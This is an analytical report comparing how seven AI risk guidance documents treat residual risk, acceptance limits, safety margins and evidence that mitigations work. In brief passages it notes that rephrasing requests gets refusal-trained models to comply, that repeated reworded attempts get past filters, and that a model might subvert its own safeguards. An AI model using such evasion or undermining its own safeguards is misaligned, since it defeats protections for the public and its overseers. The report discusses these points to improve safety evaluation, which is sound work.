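# Residual risk, risk acceptance and proof of mitigation in seven AI risk guidance documents

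## Residual risk, acceptance and verification, and the seven documents

Residual risk is the risk that remains after people take measures to reduce it. Engineers and safety regulators used the term for dams, aircraft and drugs long before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). A company that builds an AI model tests it for dangerous abilities, adds protections, and then decides whether to release it. The protections never remove all of the danger, so someone has to estimate how much is left, decide whether that is acceptable, and show that the protections work as well as the decision assumes.

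Seven documents published between January 2023 and July 2025 are relevant to that work. Three come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency: the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), its Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), and a draft on the deliberate misuse of models (AI 800-1). Two are international standards, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are promises companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is part of the European Union's regime for the most advanced models.

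### From untreated risk to acceptance

The documents define risk differently. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI RMF, treats risk as a composite of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. The international standards use a wider definition, the "effect of uncertainty", which also covers unexpected benefits. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) notes that this difference often causes confusion. The narrower sense, the probability and severity of harm, is more useful for questions of residual risk and safety.

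Suppose a small hotel has an open pool beside its ground-floor rooms. The owner estimates that, with no barrier, an unsupervised toddler has a 1 in 20 chance per season of reaching the water. This is the untreated risk. Before buying anything, she sets a limit of 1 in 1,000 per season. A limit set in advance to separate acceptable from unacceptable risk is an acceptance criterion. (NIST uses the term risk tolerance, and the Seoul commitments use thresholds.) She then puts up a fence with a self-closing gate.

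The fence is a mitigation, meaning any measure that aims to lower a risk. The documents also use the words control, safeguard and risk treatment. The fence lowers the probability of an accident, while teaching the staff to resuscitate a child would lower the severity. Some risk remains with the fence in place, because a guest may prop the gate open or a latch may stick. This is the residual risk. The owner estimates it, compares it with her limit, and then opens the pool, adds another measure or keeps the pool shut. If she opens it knowing what risk remains, her decision is called risk acceptance. Acceptance requires a known risk and an accountable person, so an owner who never noticed the faulty latch has not accepted the risk it creates.

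The toddler had no part in the decision. NIST makes the same observation about AI in *Framing Risk*, where it says that residual risk falls directly on end users and affected communities. It defines residual risk there as the risk "remaining after risk treatment", a definition taken from ISO Guide 73, an international vocabulary, though elsewhere in the AI RMF it defines it as the sum of all unmitigated risks. NIST says that documenting residual risk makes the provider think through the release and tells users what they are exposed to. The company that accepts a model's risk is rarely the party that would suffer most from it, which is a good reason to want the decision in writing.

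Risk acceptance is also unavoidable. NIST warns in the same chapter that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive, because nobody can prevent every incident and an organisation that tries will waste effort on trivial ones. A company that refuses to name an acceptable level of risk still accepts some level whenever it releases a model, but without a criterion that anyone could check.

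In practice the sequence is a loop. Under the EU Code, a company identifies its model's systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm that come with the most advanced capabilities), analyses each one, and determines whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds mitigations and starts again from identification, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Repeating the identification step matters because a mitigation can affect risks other than the one it targets. The hotel's fence, for example, might block the view of a reception clerk who used to watch the pool.

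For an AI model, the untreated risk might be that it gives a would-be poisoner usable laboratory instructions. Developers can measure something close to this by testing the model with its mitigations absent or switched off, which gives a pre-mitigation result. The mitigations might be training the model to refuse such requests, filters that block suspicious questions and answers, and checks on who may hold an account. Estimating the risk that remains is much harder than with a gate. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) explains that this is because the risk depends partly on the motives, money and skills of people outside the company, and on society's other defences. A tester may be unable to imitate a determined attacker realistically, and sometimes it would be dangerous or unethical to try. Results on one task may also say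 little about another that looks similar. NIST concludes from such difficulties in the AI RMF that failure to measure a risk is not evidence that the risk is either high or low.

### Checking that a mitigation exists and checking that it works

In the hotel example, an inspector measures the fence's height, confirms that the gate has a spring and a latch, and ticks a form. This is an implementation check, which provides evidence that a mitigation is in place. The check is useful because people do forget to install things, but it doesn't measure how far the risk has fallen.

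Suppose the inspector lets the gate swing shut a hundred times and it latches on 93 of them. If the gate is the only way in, and a toddler reaches it after a random swing, it stops the child 93 times in 100. The risk falls from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 290, which is still more than three times the owner's limit. A new latch that fails once in a hundred swings would lower the risk to 1 in 2,000, or half the limit. That gap is a safety margin, which allows for errors in the estimate and for a latch that rusts. The gate would pass the implementation check with either latch, but only the new one lowers the risk enough to justify opening the pool. The swinging test provides effectiveness evidence, which is evidence that a mitigation lowers the risk by the amount relied on.

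The phrase "by the amount relied on" is the most important part of that definition, because it is easy to show that a mitigation has some effect. The owner can open the pool only if the fence cuts the risk at least fiftyfold, so a test that shows a fourteenfold cut is good evidence that the fence reduces the risk and also that the pool should stay shut.

Medical-device makers have worked under this distinction for years. ISO 14971:2019, the international standard for managing medical-device risks, requires manufacturers to verify that each risk control measure is in place and, separately, that it is effective. For example, the maker of an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, might add a software limit on the dose rate to prevent overdoses. The maker would verify implementation by confirming that the released software contains the limit. It might verify effectiveness by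 having nurses enter excessive doses under realistic conditions and counting how many get through, including those where a nurse overrides a warning out of habit.

Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer must then evaluate the residual risk against criteria it wrote into its risk management plan at the start. If the risk is too high, it must add further controls, and if no further control is practicable, it may weigh the medical benefit against the remaining risk. It must also check whether the controls have created new dangers, such as nurses ignoring a pump that beeps too often. After dealing with each risk individually, it must evaluate the device's overall residual risk, since many small risks can add up to an unacceptable one. The standard uses "shall" for all these steps except weighing benefit against risk, for which it uses "may".

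The need for both kinds of evidence is, if anything, stronger with AI. A company can quickly confirm that a filter is running on its servers, but it is harder to show that the filter stops a patient adversary. The U.S. AI Safety Institute writes that safeguards against misuse "are often brittle": models trained to decline harmful requests often comply when someone rephrases the request or adds text around it. The institute also noted in January 2025 that few techniques existed for judging whether safeguards are adequate in real conditions.

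The vocabulary of the AI standards does not always distinguish between implementing a control and achieving its intended effect. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), India's word-for-word adoption of ISO/IEC 42001, defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk", and a note to the definition rightly adds that controls may not always have the intended effect. However, the standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out planned activities *and* achieves planned results, which combines implementation and effect in one term. A company could therefore report on the "effectiveness" of its controls, without misusing the term, by focusing mostly on whether staff completed the planned work, whereas an infusion pump maker could not.

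### Who wrote the documents, and for whom

The seven documents differ a good deal in origin and force, and these differences matter as much as their wording.

| Document | Author and date | Addressed to | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (AI RMF) | NIST, January 2023 | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems | Voluntary | In use; NIST is revising it |
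| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | NIST, July 2024 | The same organisations, for generative AI | Voluntary | Final; a companion to AI RMF 1.0 |
| Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models (AI 800-1) | U.S. AI Safety Institute at NIST, January 2025 | Mainly the initial developers of foundation models | Voluntary | Second public draft; no final version |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO and IEC, February 2023 | Organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI | Voluntary guidance, no certification | First edition |
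| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, December 2023 | Organisations that provide or use AI products and services | Voluntary, open to certification | First edition |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | UK and South Korean governments with the companies, May 2024 | Developers of the most advanced models | Public promise, no legal force | Twenty companies have joined |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Independent experts whom the European Commission appointed, July 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Voluntary means of meeting binding duties in the AI Act | In use; the Commission has enforced the duties since August 2026 |

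**The NIST documents.** NIST released the AI RMF on 26 January 2023, after workshops and several public drafts, and the Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024. A profile applies the general framework to one setting, here systems that produce text, images and other content. The framework's home page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), carries a notice that version 1.0 is under revision. The reasons are partly political. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) records that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The passages on residual risk and risk tolerance don't deal with these subjects, so they may well survive. Version 1.0 is the one to work from until NIST publishes the new text. In April 2026, NIST also announced plans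 for a further profile, for operators of critical infrastructure.

AI 800-1 covers dual-use foundation models. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks, and "dual-use" refers to models capable enough to pose a serious risk to security or public safety. NIST issued a first draft in July 2024 and a second on 15 January 2025, with comments due by 15 March, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Much of the second draft's mandate came from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, which President Trump revoked five days after the second draft came out. The draft also cited a 2020 statute and a national security memorandum as part of its mandate.

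NIST's page for AI 800-1 shows no later version. NIST also lists AI 800-3, on the statistics of model evaluations, and AI 800-4 among its publications. On 24 November 2026 it opened comments on a new draft, SP 2400-801, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a model gives a person attempting a task, and "SI" stands for super intelligence, the heading under which NIST now files its AI work. (NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), had that title by 30 September 2026 and still lists the AI RMF under its old name.) Judging by its title, the new draft covers measurement, one of the seven objectives of AI 800-1, but not planning, mitigation or disclosure, so it probably doesn't replace the whole document. AI 800-1 appears to be dormant, neither finished nor withdrawn, and a company that cites it is citing a draft. It is still worth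 reading because it covers misuse of the most capable models in more detail than the AI RMF does.

**The ISO/IEC standards.** The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to run its AI work. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets those requirements. ISO/IEC 23894 contains only guidance, so companies cannot be certified against it.

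The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 states that the standard avoids specific guidance on management processes, and its notes refer organisations to ISO/IEC 23894 for advice on managing risk. ISO/IEC 23894 in turn relies on ISO 31000:2018, the general standard on risk management, and follows its clause structure. For several of the general principles, the entry on AI reads only "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018". A reader who wants to know what ISO advises on the residual risk of an AI system may need to consult all three standards.

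**The Seoul commitments.** The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies joined at the outset, including American developers such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu AI of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Four more, among them the chipmaker Nvidia, had joined by early 2025, bringing the total to twenty. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. No authority can penalise a company that breaks its promise, so the only sanction is damage to its reputation.

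**The EU Code.** The Code is voluntary, but its Safety and Security chapter gives providers one way to meet their legal duties under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that it is adequate for meeting these duties, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A provider that does not follow the Code must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's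 *General FAQ*.

The experts who chaired the drafting wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. They warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models that are no longer at the frontier, and asked the Commission to adjust the threshold.

Kroet (2025) reported in August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission listed 21 in September 2026 and gave no reason for the lower number. The list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It also includes some small firms that are unlikely to have a model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter has little practical meaning for them. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A separate code, which news reports in the summer of 2026 said had more than 180 signatories, covers transparency requirements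 such as the labelling of AI-generated images (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

The duties in the Act have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the year between as time for providers to work with the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm. The office may demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), as 高 (2026) sets out in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It can also have a model taken off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models,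 block market access*.

Staffing is the weak point. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. A year earlier, the chairs of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. The office's power to evaluate any frontier model is less useful if it has the staff to examine only a few of them properly.

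### Required, recommended, implied, absent

Documents with such different origins need a common scale before anyone can compare their demands. Four grades are enough.

- **Required**: anyone who adopts or signs the document must do the thing in order to conform to it.
- **Recommended**: the document advises the thing, and an adopter may decline it without ceasing to be an adopter.
- **Implied**: no sentence calls for the thing, but an adopter could not sensibly do something else in the document without it.
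- **Absent**: the document neither calls for it nor depends on it.

The grade usually depends on the verb. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation "shall obtain approval from the designated management" for its plan to treat AI risks and for its acceptance of the residual ones. ISO reserves "shall" for requirements, so approval is graded as required, and an auditor can record a nonconformity if no manager has approved. The same clause also gives an example of the implied grade. It presupposes an estimate of the residual risk, because management cannot meaningfully approve a risk that nobody has estimated.

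ISO/IEC 23894 mostly uses "should", which ISO reserves for recommendations. Ignoring a recommendation may be unwise, but it does not make an organisation non-conforming.

In the EU Code, "Signatories will" implement the processes in their safety frameworks, and "Signatories commit" to adopt such a framework. Both phrases express undertakings and grade as required, though "will" may sound softer than "shall" and could be read as a forecast in everyday English. The Seoul commitments use "will" and "commit" in the same way, so their core promises also grade as required, even though there is no enforcement.

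The AI RMF is the hardest to grade because NIST wrote its core as a list of outcomes in the present tense. One outcome is, in essence, that negative residual risks to downstream acquirers and end users "are documented", with no "must" or "should". Since NIST offers the framework for voluntary use and presents these outcomes as worth achieving, the fair grade is recommended. The Generative AI Profile adds actions under the outcomes and phrases them as instructions, beginning with verbs such as "document" or "establish", but it labels them "suggested", so their grade is also recommended. A numerical limit on acceptable risk is graded absent, because NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance".

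AI 800-1 has the most permissive wording of the seven documents. Organisations "should consider" its objectives together and "can consider" them alongside other NIST guidance. The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes the practices under each objective as non-exhaustive examples, which organisations may follow in whatever way they judge appropriate and proportionate. A developer can therefore consider a practice, reject it and still meet the wording. The practices rank at the weak end of "recommended".

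"Consider" can also weaken a strong verb. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must consider the relevant controls in an annex to the standard, but it may leave controls out if it justifies each omission in writing. Qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "if practicable", which ISO/IEC 42001 and the Code both use, have a similar effect. A grade therefore has to apply to a particular action, not to the sentence or clause that contains it.

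"Required" also means required only of those who adopt or sign a document. A company that has never adopted ISO/IEC 42001 breaks no rule when it releases a model without a designated manager's approval. The consequences of a breach vary by document. A company that breaches ISO/IEC 42001 can lose its certificate, while one that breaches the Seoul commitments faces some embarrassment. A signatory that departs from the Code loses the simplest way to prove that it complies with the AI Act, and then faces a regulator that can fine it.

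Nine of the twenty companies in the Seoul group, including xAI, have also signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta, Nvidia and Samsung are among the eleven that have not. If one of them places a model with systemic risk on the European market, Article 55 applies to it in full, as do the AI Office's powers, but the Code's provisions that begin "Signatories will" do not.

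## Setting the acceptable level of risk before testing

To judge whether a residual risk is acceptable, someone has to compare it with a limit. The hotel owner had already written down a limit of 1 in 1,000 when she learned that her first latch left a risk of 1 in 290 per season, so she knew that the pool should stay shut. If she had waited for the inspector's result before choosing a limit, she might have noticed that 1 in 290 is much better than 1 in 20 and decided that it was good enough.

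A company that sets its risk limit after testing a finished AI model has stronger reasons to choose a lenient one. It has paid for the training, its rivals may be about to release something similar, and the people choosing the limit know which limits the model passes. The limit also determines how much testing the company needs. To show with 95% confidence that a filter lets through fewer than 1 in 10 dangerous requests, testers need about 30 attempts without a failure. For fewer than 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000.

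A hypothetical developer is preparing to release a model that might help someone make a poison. Before any testing, it sets a limit of 0.05 expected serious incidents a year. It defines a serious incident as a poisoning that kills someone or puts them in hospital, and that would not have happened without the model. The limit allows one incident every twenty years on average, or roughly a 5% chance in any year. Two people who agree on the estimate will also agree on whether the model is within the limit. None of the seven documents asks for a limit this specific.

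### Limits that organisations write for themselves

The AI RMF leaves the level of risk tolerance to its users. NIST defines the term as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". Organisations should follow existing laws and sector guidelines and, where there are none, "should define reasonable risk tolerance". NIST says the framework may not yet be usable where nobody has worked out how to specify a tolerance. The framework comes closest to setting a fixed level when it describes unacceptable risk. If significant harm is imminent, severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk.

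Three of the outcomes in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) depend on this tolerance. Under GOVERN 1.3, it determines how much risk management an organisation needs to do. Under MAP 1.5, the organisation determines and documents its tolerances. Under MEASURE 2.6, it demonstrates that the system's residual negative risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance", which requires a tolerance to compare with. NIST expects most users to work through the MAP outcomes before the MEASURE ones and make an initial go/no-go decision in between, but it lets them perform the functions in any order. *AI RMF Core* therefore recommends documenting a tolerance but only implies that organisations should do so before testing.

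The Generative AI Profile, in full NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), also starts from the user's own risk tolerance, but it adds something closer to a rule. One suggested action is to "establish minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" and to review them as part of the go/no-go approval of a deployment. The thresholds should reflect measurements of the model's capabilities and risks, according to the wording that the Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue that cross-references security and AI guidance, reproduces. (The action's number is GV-1.3-002 in the Secure Controls Framework's listing.)

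A minimum level of performance sets a maximum level of risk only if someone has worked out how much harm could result from the failures it allows. The invented developer could require its filter to block at least 95% of dangerous requests, and meet that threshold, without estimating how many poisonings might follow from the other 5%.

ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter about having risk criteria. In the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, clause 6.1.1 states that the organisation "shall establish and maintain" risk criteria that support "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks". Clause 6.1.2 requires the organisation to compare its risk analysis results with those criteria, so an auditor can ask to see them. The standard does not specify the threshold for acceptable risk or its units. A scale of low, medium and high, with "high" unacceptable, could conform if repeated assessments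 can produce consistent, valid and comparable results.

The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 says that the order of the requirements does not "imply the order in which they are implemented", so the clause numbers alone don't determine when an organisation must set its risk criteria. The organisation needs the criteria by the time it compares its risks against them, but an auditor would find it hard to fault it for writing them the day before.

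A note to clause 6.1.1 refers organisations to ISO/IEC 23894 and to ISO/IEC 38507, a standard on the governance of AI, for help in deciding how much risk to retain. Clause 6.3.4 of ISO/IEC 23894, "Defining risk criteria", builds on clause 6.3.4 of ISO 31000, which advises an organisation to specify at the start of the assessment the amount and type of risk it may or may not take, and to keep the criteria under review. This is the clearest advice on timing in the three ISO standards, but it is only a recommendation.

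### Limits on risk and limits on capability

The invented developer's 0.05 is a limit on risk. The developer could instead have set a limit on capability, for example that people with no training in chemistry must not complete more than a tenth of the steps in a synthesis with the model's help. *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1* (Schuett, Williams and colleagues, 2024) defines a risk threshold by the probability and severity of harm, and a capability threshold by what the model can do and which mitigations would be adequate. It reserves "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the mitigations. The five authors work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, and one of them, Markus Anderljung, was also a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU Code.

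The case for capability limits is that evaluators can test them more reliably. A risk estimate also depends on facts that evaluators cannot learn by testing the model. Suppose a team believes that 40 people a year would try to use a model to poison someone, and that 1 in 1,000 would succeed because of it. The estimate is 0.04 incidents a year, under a limit of 0.05. If 80 people would try, the estimate rises to 0.08 and exceeds the limit, though the model has not changed. In the Generative AI Profile, NIST attributes part of the difficulty of estimating risk to the "generally immature state of the science of AI measurement and safety".

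Risk limits are more principled than capability limits, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, because they apply directly to the harm that people want to avoid. A capability limit is the same for a model available to a thousand vetted chemists and for one in a free app with a hundred million users. It also doesn't account for defences outside the model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out in AI 800-1 that harm usually requires a chain of tasks, only some of which a model makes easier, and that controls on physical materials may matter more than the model does. A capability limit can therefore be either too lax or needlessly strict.

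Schuett and colleagues recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds, at different stages. A company would use a risk threshold mainly to set its capability thresholds, then decide on deployment by testing the model against those, with the risk estimate as an additional input. The invented developer would start from 0.05, work out how capable the model could be, with given filters, before the risk exceeded that figure, and test for that level of capability. This division seems sensible, though it moves the uncertainty into the conversion from risk to capability rather than removing it. The company can at least do that conversion in advance and show it to others.

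No best practice existed in 2024 for setting either risk thresholds or capability thresholds. For risk thresholds, Schuett and colleagues list four methods: adapting limits from other industries, weighing harms against benefits, surveying the public, and looking at the risks people already accept or live with. They write that most developers set capability thresholds through a "somewhat unstructured process". Developers imagine how harm might occur, then define capability levels using risk thresholds and studies of how much the model helps people.

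NIST removed risk thresholds from Practice 2.1 of AI 800-1 between the first draft and the second. In the July 2024 draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to identify a level of misuse risk they consider unacceptable and to define a risk threshold for each threat profile (a combination of an attacker, a task and a harm), weighing the model's benefits as they did so. The January 2025 draft instead advises them to match expected capabilities with appropriate mitigations and to "consider the risk in the context of organizational risk tolerances". NIST did not include this change among the five key updates it listed when it announced the second draft.

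The change only partly follows the advice of Schuett and colleagues, who wanted NIST to add capability thresholds and keep basing its recommendations on thresholds. Under the second draft, developers match mitigations to capabilities without setting a point at which a capability becomes too dangerous. The draft still implies a limit, because the documentation for Practice 5.3 includes the basis for finding that a deployment's risks were within the organisation's tolerances.

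One of the announced updates affects how a developer should write a limit. AI 800-1 applies to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and other models. The invented developer's limit follows this approach by counting only poisonings that would not have happened without the model. Otherwise, a company could exceed its limit because of crimes its model did not contribute to.

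The Seoul commitments allow either kind of limit. Companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to monitor how close a model is to breaching them. The thresholds are required in the sense that a signatory without them has broken its promise. The commitments also recommend, using the word "should", that companies take input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate, and explain how they chose the thresholds.

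### Measure 4.1 of the EU Code, step by step

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) has the most detailed procedure. It is in Measure 4.1 and applies to every systemic risk that a signatory has identified.

Under the Code, the signatory first defines risk tiers, or levels of danger. It must define them in terms of the model's capabilities, and may also use the model's behavioural tendencies, risk estimates or other suitable metrics. The tiers must be measurable, so the signatory could use a stated score on a stated set of laboratory tasks, but not a description such as "dangerously good at chemistry".

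At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached. Otherwise, a company could use a scale whose top tier its current model had already passed, and further improvement would never trigger a new response. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and outline the mitigations it would need at each tier.

A signatory may use criteria other than tiers if tiers do not suit the risk, except for the four risks that the Code specifies for every signatory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The invented developer is concerned about a chemical risk, so if it were a signatory, it would need capability tiers as well as its figure of 0.05 incidents a year. It could use that figure to justify where it placed the tiers.

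Signatories then describe how they use the tiers to decide whether each risk and the model's overall systemic risk are acceptable, and justify how this "ensures" that the risks are acceptable. "Ensures" sets a high standard, but the Code never defines an acceptable risk. Its glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable, which leaves the level to each signatory. The overall assessment matters because a model could fall just below the limit for each of four risks and still be too dangerous in total.

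Finally, the signatory applies the criteria with a safety margin. Samwald and colleagues require the margin to be appropriate for the risk and to allow for three sources of uncertainty:

- **Changes in the sources of risk.** The model may become more capable after the assessment, for instance when users connect it to new tools.
- **Errors in the assessment.** Testers may fail to draw out everything the model can do. A company whose earlier assessments proved too optimistic should allow for that as well.
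- **Failures of mitigations.** People may get around a filter or switch it off, and a model might subvert its own safeguards.

The Code does not specify how large the margin must be. A signatory that uses capability tiers could create one by applying a tier's mitigations when a model scores somewhat below that tier. For example, if a tier begins when a model completes half of the laboratory tasks, the signatory might apply that tier's mitigations once the model completes 40%. The signatory must give details of its margins in the Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office before release.

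AI 800-1 is the only other document of the seven with a safety margin, and the margin is optional. Under Practice 5.3, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers "consider" leaving a buffer, with a larger one for more severe or less certain risks. In the first draft, the buffer lies between the estimated risk and the organisation's risk tolerance, which gives a rule that anyone can check. In the second, it lies between the estimated risk and the risk expected in the real world, so it works as a correction to the estimate, and a developer can apply it without having a risk tolerance.

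The Code also does more than the other documents to make companies set their criteria early, though it does not require them to do so before testing. The criteria are part of the company's safety framework, which the company must confirm within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before placing it on the market. Since the AI Act requires notification soon after a provider knows that a model will cross the computing threshold, the framework will often be due during training. A company may revise its framework later, but it must record how and why, and give the AI Office the unredacted update within five business days. There would therefore be a dated record if a signatory loosened a tier after seeing its test results.

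| Document | A limit | Form of the limit | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Recommended | Risk tolerance, in any form | Absent |
| Generative AI Profile | Recommended | Minimum thresholds for performance or assurance | Absent |
| AI 800-1, second draft | Implied | Risk tolerance, in any form | Recommended, weakly |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Recommended | Risk criteria, in any form | Absent |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Required | Risk criteria, in any form | Absent |
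| Seoul commitments | Required | Thresholds for severe risks | Absent |
| EU Code | Required | Measurable capability tiers | Required |

### Who should set the limit

In all seven documents the organisation sets its own limit. One objection is that a company which profits from a release should not decide how much danger other people must live with. NIST defines tolerance as "readiness to bear the risk", which makes sense for a firm risking its own money, but most of the people whom a poisoner might harm have no stake in the developer's objectives. NIST also observes that tolerances may differ because of organisations' priorities and resources, so a company short of cash might reasonably, by its own standards, accept more danger to the public.

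Limits that companies set separately can also add up to a total risk that nobody has decided is acceptable. If each of the twenty companies in the Seoul group adopted the invented developer's limit and just met it, the public could expect one serious poisoning a year. The Code's test of overall risk does not address this total, because it covers the risks of one model, not the whole industry.

There were no agreed numbers for a regulator to impose when NIST wrote the AI RMF, and Schuett and colleagues found no best practice a year and a half later. This is a better reason to delay setting a limit than to leave the choice to companies permanently. A government could start from the numerical limits that regulators of other dangerous industries have, and it could use the same four methods that Schuett and colleagues offer to developers.

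Differences in context are another argument for self-set limits, though a much weaker one for the most advanced general-purpose models. NIST calls acceptable risk "highly contextual", and a single limit would make no sense for the AI RMF, which covers everything from film recommendations to medical diagnosis. But the most advanced general-purpose models are similar products with similar dangers, as the Code implies by listing the same four risks for every signatory.

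The more persuasive reply is that a company may choose its limit but must justify it to someone with power over the company. Under the Code, the AI Office sees the criteria and the reasoning behind them. It receives every signatory's framework, so it can also compare them and ask why one company's tiers are much more permissive than another's. This reply works only for the Code. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can check that criteria exist and that the organisation applies them, but the standard sets no level to judge them against, and nobody reviews a tolerance set under the AI RMF.

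Even the AI Office has little to measure a justification against. The Code requires "appropriate" tiers, and its glossary explains that word partly in terms of best practice, which it defines as what providers of such models accept as best. If every company set lenient tiers, a lenient tier would look normal. The glossary also refers to the state of the art, which goes beyond best practice, so the office could hold companies to a higher standard than what their peers do, but it would still have to define that standard.

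### Two rules for the safety margin

The hypothetical developer has a limit of 0.05 and now needs a margin. Its tests will produce a central estimate of the residual risk and a range of uncertainty around it. It is considering two rules for setting the margin.

Under the doubling rule, it doubles the central estimate and compares the result with 0.05, so the model passes only if the central estimate is 0.025 or lower. Under the upper-end rule, it instead compares the top of the range with 0.05. It would also have to define the top of the range, for instance as the value it thinks the true risk has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding.

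The two rules can give different results unless the top of the range is exactly twice the central estimate. If the central estimate is 0.02 and the range extends to 0.09, the model passes under the doubling rule, which gives 0.04, but fails under the upper-end rule. If the central estimate is 0.03 and the range extends only to 0.04, the model fails under the doubling rule, which gives 0.06, but passes under the upper-end rule.

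The upper-end rule fits the advice in AI 800-1 better, since the margin grows as the estimate becomes less certain. But it rewards overconfidence. A careful team that lists everything it doesn't know will report a wide range, and may fail where a careless team with the same model would report a narrow range and pass. A range calculated from test results may also leave out later events, such as someone publishing a new way around the filter.

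The doubling rule is harder to manipulate, and it leaves some room for such events. But the factor of two is arbitrary. If the developer's past estimates were too low by a factor of three, doubling would not be enough, and the Code's reference to the historical accuracy of assessments would be a reason against using the rule.

A developer could defend either rule to the AI Office, or require the model to pass both. Choosing between them after the tests would be hard to defend, because the developer would already know which rule the model passes.

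## What evidence each document asks for that mitigations work

To keep its model within the limit of 0.05 serious incidents a year, the invented developer adds three mitigations: training that makes the model refuse requests about poisons, a filter that screens questions and answers, and identity checks on account holders. Whether these are enough depends on how well they work, so the developer needs effectiveness evidence. An implementation check is much cheaper, and under several of the seven documents a company could offer one instead.

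### What a list of filters proves

Suppose the developer's safety file has one page on the filter. It lists the filter's version, the date it went live, the share of traffic it covers (100%) and the name of the engineer who installed it. The page is useful because it would reveal a configuration error that left a tenth of the traffic unfiltered, which would be dangerous. But it doesn't show how many dangerous requests the filter stops, if any.

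Testing the filter helps only if the test is large enough. A developer can report a 95% success rate whether the filter blocks 19 of 20 dangerous requests or 190 of 200. But at the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could be as high as about 25% after the smaller test and about 9% after the larger one.

A failure rate per request also understates what a persistent person can do. If a filter misses 5% of requests at random, someone who tries 50 different wordings has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. The chance of a poisoning is lower, since one answer is rarely enough and the developer may close the account first. But real attackers keep what works and build on it rather than choosing wordings at random. A fixed list of test requests is therefore weak evidence of how a mitigation would hold up against a determined attacker, and good evidence that it prevents misuse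 has to come partly from people who are trying to break it.

### Verification without a specified test

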